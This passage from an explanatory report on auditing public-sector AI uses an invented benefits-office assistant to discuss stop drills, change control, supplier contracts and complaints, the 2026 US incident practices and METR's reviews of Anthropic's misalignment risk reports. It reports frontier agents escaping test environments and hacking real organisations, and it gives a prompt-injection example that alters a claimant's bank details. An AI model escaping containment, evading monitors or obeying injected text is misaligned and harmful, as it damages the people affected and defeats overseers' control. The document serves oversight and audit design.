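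In October 2024, the Netherlands Court of Audit published a wider survey, *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), in which 70 organisations reported 433 AI systems, 167 of them still experimental. The organisations had not weighed the risks against the opportunities for more than half of the systems, and had published only 5% of all the systems in the public algorithm register. The auditors also concluded that organisations had an incentive to classify their systems as low-risk. That July, the Dutch privacy regulator had warned that government agencies still widely used discriminatory algorithms, according to Dutch News' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024). Neither source retested the original nine, so those nine may have improved while the general picture stayed poor.

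Australia's national audit office reported a similar gap in *Governance of Artificial Intelligence at the Australian Taxation Office* (2025). The tax office had adopted data ethics principles, but about three-quarters of its AI models in use had no completed data ethics assessment. The auditors judged the tax office's arrangements for AI only partly effective. Other auditors can easily repeat this check, using only a list of the models in use and any completed assessments.

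### Who can change the system, and who can stop it?

Suppose the benefits office's policy names the benefits manager as the assistant's owner and allows three people to edit the system prompt. The auditor asks the IT department which accounts can edit it and gets a list of 11. Two belong to people who have left, and the vendor's support staff share another. The auditor should also ask the manager for an example of a change she refused or delayed. If she has never seen a change before it went live, she does not own the assistant in practice.

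The policy also says that the manager can stop the assistant within 15 minutes. To test this, the auditor gives the duty officer an invented report that the assistant is sending unapproved letters, and times the response. The duty officer takes 50 minutes to find out that the manager is on leave and has no deputy. A technician then disables the assistant's account in five minutes, but its existing access tokens keep working for another 40 minutes. At 25 drafts an hour, the assistant could have produced about 40 drafts before it stopped, compared with six in the time the policy allows.

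An exercise like this should also test whether the office can work without the assistant. The FBI's *Decide Before the Warning Arrives*, a guide to preparing for fast, automated attacks, advises organisations to choose one everyday task, such as a customer paying a bill. They repeat the task after each test to confirm that the service still works. The guide also advises them to decide in advance who may take the service offline and what technicians can change after hours. In the benefits office, a caseworker could decide one claim by hand while the assistant is off.

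Stopping a system can cause harm too. The Netherlands Court of Audit found that when the Dutch Social Insurance Bank switched off an algorithm that assessed applications for personal care budgets, staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse. Saul (2026), who leads an incident response team at Amazon Web Services, advises organisations to work out beforehand what they can isolate without breaking the live service, and the consequences of doing nothing. The benefits office could switch off the five tools that change records or send messages and keep the seven that only read. Caseworkers would still get drafts, and the duty officer would probably hesitate less to use a switch that doesn't halt the whole office.

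### The manager widens access on a Friday

In this invented case, 60 housing claims are stuck because the landlords' letters have ended up in the disability team's folder. At 4.40 on a Friday afternoon, the benefits manager lets the assistant read the whole folder, which also contains several thousand medical reports. She means to reverse the change on Monday but forgets until Wednesday morning.

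When the auditor arrives a month later, the file contains a completed change form with two signatures. The auditor compares the times and finds that the document system recorded the new permission at 4.40 pm on Friday, before the form was completed at 9.15 on Monday.

| What the office must show | Record that would prove it | What the auditor finds |
|---|---|---|
| Someone requested the change | A request from before the change that names the folder, the reason and an end date | A request from Monday with no end date |
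| Someone assessed it | A dated note on what the assistant could newly read and which tools could pass it on | The word "low" in the box for risk |
| The right person approved it | Approval, given before the change, from whoever is responsible for the disability team's files | Signatures from the manager and a technician, but none from the disability team |
| The office could reverse it | The earlier settings, a successful test of restoring them, and a list of what the assistant read and wrote meanwhile | The earlier settings, but no list |

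The missing list matters most to claimants. Restoring the old permission took a minute, but the assistant had already produced about 400 drafts on Monday and Tuesday. Its traces show that 35 of them drew on the disability folder and 15 of those used a medical report. Somebody has to check those 15 decisions, remove any notes the assistant made from the reports, and confirm that the reports no longer appear in the housing team's search results.

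The manager had a good reason to act, and a rule that makes 60 families wait until Monday will tempt people to ignore it. The office needs an emergency route, with an approver on call, access that expires automatically that night and a review on the next working day. In this case, the manager could have fixed the problem more simply by moving the 60 letters to the right folder, without changing the assistant's permissions.

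To find out whether an unapproved change was a one-off, the auditor draws a sample of changes and traces each to its approval. The sample must come from the systems' own records of changes, because a sample drawn from approved forms would miss any change without one. Suppose the records show 400 changes to prompts, permissions, tools and document sources in a quarter, and six of the 60 sampled took effect before anyone approved them. The rate for all 400 is then probably between 5% and 20%, or about 20 to 80 changes.

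The auditor should also list every open exception and its end date. If an exception expired in March but is still in effect in October, it has become the normal setting without anyone approving the change.

### What the office can demand from its suppliers

A purchase contract determines much of what an organisation can check later. Brand and colleagues list technical documentation, access to both sides' data and monitoring after launch among the points that matter when public bodies buy AI. In its cybersecurity performance goals, CISA recommends contracts that require suppliers to report security incidents and vulnerabilities within a set time. Davis and colleagues point out that makers of medical devices also audit their component suppliers.

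The auditor can test such a clause by having the office use it. If the contract gives the benefits office a right to the vendor's test results, the office should ask for them and record how long they take to arrive and whether they cover the version in use. For incident reports, the auditor can look for a fault the vendor announced publicly and check when and how the office heard about it. If the office learned of it from a news site, either the clause isn't working or nobody is reading the vendor's notices.

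A vendor may add an AI feature, at no extra charge, to software the office already uses. The feature could skip the office's approval process if that process starts only when somebody spends money, so the auditor should pick a few recent product updates and ask who decided to switch on the new features.

In *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (2022), Mökander and Floridi describe how they observed the drug company AstraZeneca for 12 months as it prepared for and went through an ethics-based audit of its AI, which compared the company's conduct with ethical principles. The main difficulties are common in other kinds of corporate governance. The company had to apply the same standards across units that ran their own affairs, decide which systems the audit should cover, get staff to change how they worked, and measure whether any of this affected outcomes.

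Outside suppliers limited the audit as well. A company's principles bind only its own staff, so when AstraZeneca used a system built by a supplier, what an auditor could check depended partly on what the supplier was willing to show. The benefits office buys its model and has less bargaining power than a multinational, so it should negotiate audit access before signing, while the vendor still wants the sale.

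Mökander and Floridi studied one company and did not show that the audit made its AI fairer or safer. Their account is still useful for planning because it suggests that an auditor may spend more time agreeing on the scope and finding the right people than testing models.

### Training and complaints

A training register can be complete even if some staff were trained too late or learned outdated instructions. Suppose all 40 caseworkers in the invented office have a certificate. The auditor compares each certificate's date with the date of that person's first approval, and finds that six people approved drafts before their training. The auditor then asks several caseworkers to show how they would reject a draft, report a strange letter and get the assistant stopped. If two of them try to phone someone who no longer works there, the office should correct the training material before it orders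 another course.

Complaints can reveal errors that every internal check has missed, if people know where to send them. In *Understanding algorithms* (2021), which preceded the audit of the nine algorithms, the Netherlands Court of Audit concluded that the government's interests, rather than those of citizens, were central to its algorithms. The court wanted citizens to know where they could ask questions and lodge objections.

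Warnings help only if someone acts on them. A Dutch parliamentary inquiry into the government's treatment of suspected benefit fraud found that several bodies, including the national ombudsman, had pointed out problems with benefits law, but that the government had failed to take these problems seriously and change the law (NL Times, *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov’t was “blind to the people” & failed the public*, 2024). The inquiry also criticised the highest administrative court, which had approved an all-or-nothing approach for years despite knowing its "disastrous consequences".

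In the benefits office, 100 letters a week were wrong because the index held last year's earnings limit. If 3% of those claimants complain, the office receives three complaints a week. A clerk could correct all three within a day and meet every target for speed, while the other 97 people keep the wrong decision. Three similar complaints in one week should have led somebody to look for the cause and find the old document. The auditor should therefore sample closed complaints and check whether anyone looked for the cause and for other people affected.

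The auditor can also send in a complaint from a made-up claimant and follow it. The complaint needs to reach someone who can read the assistant's trace, because a clerk who can read only the letter may just explain the wrong decision again.

### The October 2026 US practices

During the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies disclosed that their models had got out of test environments and hacked real organisations and websites (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). In October, three US agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, responded with ten voluntary practices in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation* (2026). The US government now prefers the term "super intelligence", or SI, to AI.

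The agencies wrote the practices mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) notes that the practices emphasise models that companies have not yet released or that have reduced safeguards, but adds that they "may also apply" to deployers. In its announcement, NSA (2026) strongly encouraged every organisation that uses such systems to adopt the practices. The benefits office therefore has no duty to follow them unless it adopts them.

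An *SI control incident* occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator has set. It counts even if no outsider is affected. A *near-miss* is an event that could foreseeably have led to one. The definition of a control incident excludes actions caused by prompt injection, because the agencies treat an attacker's text as an instruction. If a prompt injection in a claimant's letter causes the assistant to change a family's bank details, that isn't a control incident. The family still loses its money, so the office should write a broader definition for its own use.

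To prepare, organisations should limit what agents can reach, allow network traffic only to approved addresses where possible, and build ways to terminate an agent quickly. They should plan for agents that frequently find and exploit mistakes in the set-up. The practices also call for a written policy for responding to particular scenarios, software that enforces it automatically, severity scores, drills and a way for outsiders to report problems. The agencies leave further work on severity scores for later, so the benefits office would have to decide for itself whether ten wrong letters are more serious than one leaked medical report.

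The agencies advise organisations to collect, preserve and analyse evidence, and to shut down the unwanted activity. These aims can conflict. The agencies also recommend running agents on infrastructure that is discarded after one use, which limits what an agent can leave behind but can also destroy the evidence. In a drill, the auditor should let staff shut the system down and then ask them for the traces and network logs. If these disappeared with the test machine, the organisation needs to copy them elsewhere while the agent runs.

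Before an agent resumes work, the organisation should check and strengthen the measures that contain it. It should also test its monitoring. According to Johnson, the guidance warns against relying solely on other AI systems to watch an agent. Executives should hear about the risks before they help decide whether to pause or restart a project. Because a signed approval doesn't show that the measures work, an auditor can look for a record that someone repeated the action that caused the incident and saw the system block it before the decision to restart.

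**Report.** The last three practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. The benefits office can prepare by listing whom it would have to contact after a leak and drafting the letter to claimants. The auditor can send a harmless test message from outside the organisation to the office's reporting address and time the reply.

The practices are too recent for anyone to know whether they reduce harm. Several also depend on the organisation's own choices, including what counts as severe. The practices are still more useful to an auditor than a general promise to handle incidents well, because each one should leave something to inspect, such as a drill report or a blocked test.

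The best evidence of how the rules work in practice is what the organisation did after earlier incidents. In *Incident Response* (2026), FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies, expects providers to write a report after each incident and act on the lessons. In the benefits office, the auditor can take the last report, list the repairs promised in it and test each one. If one of them was to hold letters until they are approved, the auditor tries to send an unapproved test letter.

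This office sent out about 104 wrong letters a week because of an old document and misapplied rules, so luck could not explain an empty incident register for those months. It would mean that either nobody noticed the errors or nobody thought a wrong decision about someone's housing was an incident.

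## Who carries out these audits, and how far can they be trusted?

At the invented benefits office, anyone from the internal audit team to a university researcher could check the assistant. They would see different evidence, and some would have little power to act on what they found.

| Auditor | What they can usually see | Who usually pays | Who can act on the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit team | Almost everything inside the city, but little of the supplier's model | The city | City managers, who may be responsible for the fault |
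| Paid outside firm | Whatever its contract allows | The organisation it audits | The client |
| Certification body | Procedures and a sample of records | The organisation that wants the certificate | The certifier, by refusing or withdrawing the certificate |
| Regulator | Whatever its legal powers cover | Taxpayers, or fees from the industry | The regulator, by ordering changes or issuing fines |
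| Public audit office | Government records and staff | Taxpayers | Ministers, lawmakers and the audited agency |
| Independent researcher | The public product and published documents | Universities, charities or news organisations | Nobody directly, though publicity can help |

Vadlamani and colleagues rank auditors by how much of the AI system they can inspect. Internal teams often have *white-box* access, so they can see how the system works inside. Outside firms typically get partial, or *grey-box*, access, and independent researchers have *black-box* access, so they see only what goes in and what comes out. This ranking fits a company that builds its own model, but the benefits office buys its model. Its internal auditors therefore have only black-box access to the model, though they can open every log and permission list in the system around it.

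Internal auditors can also start before launch, when a fault hasn't hurt anyone yet. Verma and colleagues report that outsiders tend to distrust internal audits, partly because organisations rarely publish the results. Public audit offices do publish their results, as the Dutch audit of nine algorithms showed, but they mostly have to rely on others to make the changes they recommend.

The best evidence on whether it matters how auditors are paid comes from pollution audits. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants used to choose and pay the firms that measured their emissions. Esther Duflo and other economists ran a two-year experiment in which some plants got a randomly assigned auditor instead. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and a second team repeated some of their measurements. The auditors became about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the pollution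 limit, and the plants then cut their emissions. The experiment changed several things, so it doesn't isolate the effect of payment, but a regulator could copy the whole arrangement for AI audits.

### What an auditor needs to see

For the surrounding system, access to the model is often less useful than access to ordinary office records. In the benefits office, the auditor would need:

- **Settings.** The auditor should watch someone export the system prompt, tool permissions and network rules, because a document prepared for the audit may describe how the system ought to be set up.
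- **Logs.** These should include the case database's own change history. The auditor, not the office, should choose which weeks to examine.
- **Test accounts.** The auditor needs accounts with different permissions, made-up claimants and a test copy of the system.
- **Staff interviews.** Caseworkers may describe shortcuts that appear in no procedure, especially if their manager isn't in the room.
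- **Supplier records.** The auditor needs the dates of model updates, incident notices and the names of any other companies that handle the data.

If the office or the supplier refuses any of these, the auditor should say in the report which conclusions that affects.

The terms for reviewing AI developers can vary widely. METR, which evaluates whether AI models could cause catastrophic harm, used internal materials, written answers and staff interviews for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), its reviewers read five passages Anthropic had removed from the public version, saw a draft internal review and got answers to more than two dozen questions.

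The outside investigation of a break-in by OpenAI's agents was much narrower. The agents had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything non-public from their report. A fixed list of questions is a serious limit after an incident, because investigators often don't know what to ask until they have seen the logs.

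### How much can data replace access?

Goyal and colleagues also measured what auditors gain from seeing more of a model. They simulated each auditor with a *probe*, a small neural network trained to do one audit task, and varied three resources. *Access* ranged from the model's final output to its hidden layers, the intermediate stages of its calculation. *Data* was the number of queries or transcripts, and *compute* was the size of the probe.

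For two of the tasks, the score is the chance that the probe ranks a random bad response as more suspicious than a random honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

| Task | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | More queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 with medium or large probes. More access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03 |
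| Detect when a developer reports the model's answer to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | With only the final prediction, the score stayed at about 0.5 however much data or compute the probe had. Each of three further levels of access added 0.05 to 0.08 |
| Detect lies | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | The hidden layer nearest the output added 0.13. Each further layer added 0.01 or less |

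The fairness result makes sense because the gap is a difference between averages of the model's outputs. The probe already collects these outputs and mainly needs more of them. But a dishonest developer can substitute a plausible answer for the model's real one, and collecting more plausible answers won't reveal the switch.

For detecting lies, more training data made up for most of the missing access, but not all of it. A probe trained on 3,000 transcripts without access to any of the model's hidden layers scored 0.90, slightly below the 0.92 of a probe trained on 100 transcripts with access to one hidden layer. With 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer, the score was 0.98. These scores apply only to the kind of lie in the training data. On other kinds, the average score with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and extra data sometimes made the probes worse.

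Goyal and colleagues tested only models, so their findings don't extend to the surrounding systems. Even access to all of a model's hidden layers would not show an auditor that a tool can send letters before a caseworker approves them. Goyal and colleagues suggest that later studies could vary access to logs and internal documents in the same way.

An experiment could test how an audit team's access affects the number of faults it finds. Researchers would plant 30 faults in a copy of the benefits system, such as an expired rule in memory and an account that belongs to a former employee. Some teams would get only documents and interviews, while others would also get logs, or logs and test accounts. Comparing how many faults the teams found per day would show which access is worth negotiating for. Each group would need several teams, since one unusually good auditor could otherwise skew the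 result.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' *misalignment* was low as of July. A misaligned model pursues aims that its developer did not intend. On 20 October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

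The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the risk report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it, but removed nothing. The reviewers made small changes in response to Anthropic's comments and kept all their conclusions.

Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, so a more capable model could make the verdict obsolete even if every safeguard stayed the same. An auditor could reach a similar verdict on the benefits assistant if it had no tool for stopping payments, but that verdict would no longer hold once the office added one.

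Jurkovic and colleagues called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Whenever auditors have to leave evidence out of a report, they should at least tell readers whether it made them more or less confident.

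METR had reached a similarly mixed conclusion in the spring. Reviewing Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from AI automating research was very low, but only because of evidence that had appeared after the model's release. The reviewers found the report's own evidence inadequate and discovered that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no".

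METR's access has since grown. Akinai (2026), in a Japanese news article, reports that Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR staff were getting company hardware, office space and nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team. But in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the assessors had found most informative, saying this protected confidential information that could speed up its competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing. In the accompanying *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the July models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

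Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that accountants with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. The criticism in METR's reviews makes them hard to dismiss as a favour to Anthropic, but Gyges is right about authority. Anthropic could have stopped the October review, and the public can't know how many critical reviews a company with a veto has blocked.

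Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "auditing" AI companies may be premature, because they make few standardised claims about risk that an auditor could clearly verify or disprove. METR has to offer expert judgement where a financial auditor could apply a rule. The benefits office is easier to audit in this respect, because an auditor can test whether caseworkers catch at least 59 of 61 planted errors, and a second auditor can repeat the test.

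### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers software that replaces or substantially assists an employer's judgement in hiring or promotion. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* summarises the main duties. Employers must get the software independently audited for bias every year, publish the results and tell candidates that they use it. Those that don't comply can face civil penalties.

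The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and racial or ethnic groups. If it selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the *impact ratio* for women is 24 ÷ 30, or 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and still meet the audit requirement. In some circumstances an auditor may use data from other employers, so the ratio may not reflect how the tool treats this employer's applicants. Nobody has to check whether the tool picks good employees or whether recruiters read the applications it ranks low.

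In 2024, Lucas Wright and other researchers reported that 155 student investigators had checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may have decided that their recruiters had enough discretion to put the software outside the law. An applicant or researcher who finds no audit on an employer's website can't tell from the site why it's missing.

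The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection can investigate, but it had much the same difficulty. The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, examined its enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and found it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The problems included poor complaint handling and inaccurate compliance reviews. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the department found one case of possible non-compliance among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's auditors found 17. The Comptroller's office said in a newsletter reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025) that the department had particular trouble when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or post an audit.

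That weakness comes partly from the law's design. The public evidence that an employer uses a covered tool comes mainly from the employer, so a company that stays silent attracts less attention than one that publishes an unfavorable ratio. The department could look elsewhere, for example by asking software vendors to name their New York customers. It has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. The city has a similar problem with its own software. A later state audit, covered by City & State (2026), found that the city relies on agencies to report their own AI tools.

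### What an audit opinion or certificate promises

*Assurance* is the confidence that an auditor's conclusion gives the people who rely on it. Financial auditors distinguish two levels of assurance, and other auditors have adopted the distinction.

For *reasonable assurance*, the auditor does enough testing to give a positive opinion, such as "In our opinion, caseworkers approved letters before they went out, in all material respects." This assurance is high but not absolute, because auditors work from samples and people can hide things. For *limited assurance*, the auditor does less, perhaps reading the approval policy, questioning the manager and comparing a few totals. The conclusion is therefore weaker, such as "Nothing came to our attention that suggests letters went out without approval." An auditor who barely looked could truthfully write that sentence, so a reader should check which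 tests support it. A client can also hire a firm to carry out specified tests and report the results without an overall conclusion.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how an organisation manages its AI, not whether a particular system works. It normally lasts three years, with a shorter check each year. Suppose the benefits office's vendor earns the certificate in January and in March gives the assistant a tool for stopping payments. At the next yearly check, the certifier may confirm that the vendor has a procedure for approving new tools and test that procedure on another product. The certificate would remain valid even though the certifier had never seen the tool run.

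The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled many of its breast implants with industrial silicone not approved for medical use. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland had certified the company's quality system, but the company knew when the inspectors were coming and hid the silicone from them. EU law now requires certifiers of higher-risk medical devices to make unannounced visits to manufacturers at least once every five years, and to visit their suppliers where appropriate.

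Certificates for AI management systems are still useful for choosing between vendors, since a vendor with no procedure for approving new tools is a riskier choice. But the city would have to commission separate tests of the system it runs in the benefits office. The AI Act doesn't guarantee such tests, because it lets providers of systems that assess benefit claims check their own compliance and requires an outside body mainly for some biometric systems.

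### Secrecy and security

Companies have real reasons to limit auditors' access. Goyal and colleagues cite research showing that outsiders can extract training data or copy a model's abilities even through ordinary queries. Full access to the trained parameters would be riskier, because nobody can recall a stolen copy. In the benefits office, the logs contain payslips and medical reports, and each auditor account adds a credential that an attacker could steal.

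Financial auditors handle similar conflicts. They read contracts, payrolls and unpublished results under a duty of confidentiality, and a listed company can't refuse them because its figures are sensitive. US inspectors can enter a medical-device factory and examine its records, but the law restricts what they may disclose. Bank supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has cited this as a precedent for placing evaluators inside AI companies. But the supervisors' authority comes from the law, so the bank can't withdraw it after a critical report.

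These examples weaken the case for withholding evidence about the surrounding system, most of which reveals little about how the model works. They don't show that every auditor should get a copy of the model, because a competitor could run a stolen copy, a risk that a stolen bank ledger doesn't carry. The city could let the auditor read logs on an office computer, hide claimants' names where the test doesn't need them, and close the test accounts when the work ends. If the supplier won't share its full change history, it could still confirm the dates on which the model changed.

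Keeping an audit's results secret is harder to justify than keeping its evidence secret. The supplier has a fair reason to keep its filter's exact rules private, since attackers could use them. That reason doesn't justify withholding the finding that the filter removes claim references from appeal letters.

### Do audits reduce harm?

The Gujarat experiment shows that better audits can reduce harm, because the plants polluted less. The best-known evidence for AI is weaker. A 2018 audit found that three companies' software for guessing people's gender from photographs made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. When Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini later retested the three companies' products, error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Products from two companies that the first audit had not named still misclassified 31.4%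 and 22.5% of these women.

The comparison suggests that public criticism helped, but the companies were not a random sample, and the three might have improved without it. They also knew what the auditors had measured and could have focused on improving that. The retest counted wrong labels, not harm to people where the software was used.

There is even less evidence for audits of whole deployed systems. METR's reviewers caught a miscounted survey answer, but neither that nor the AstraZeneca study shows that anyone was safer afterwards. There is no good estimate of how many people New York's law has protected from discrimination, and compliance is so low that a before-and-after comparison would be weak evidence of what audits can do. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic and hiring tools affect employees. The study could supply some of the missing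 facts about harm, but it isn't a test of the audits.

A regulator could directly test whether audits reduce mistakes. Suppose 40 cities use similar benefits assistants. The regulator could randomly choose 20 for a full audit this year and audit the other 20 next year. Before the second round, experienced staff who don't know which cities were audited would decide a sample of claims again in all 40 and count the wrong letters. They should also count delays, because an office could avoid some wrong letters by making everyone wait longer. Making 20 cities wait a year is easier to justify if there are only enough auditors for 20 audits a year, since half the cities would have to wait anyway.
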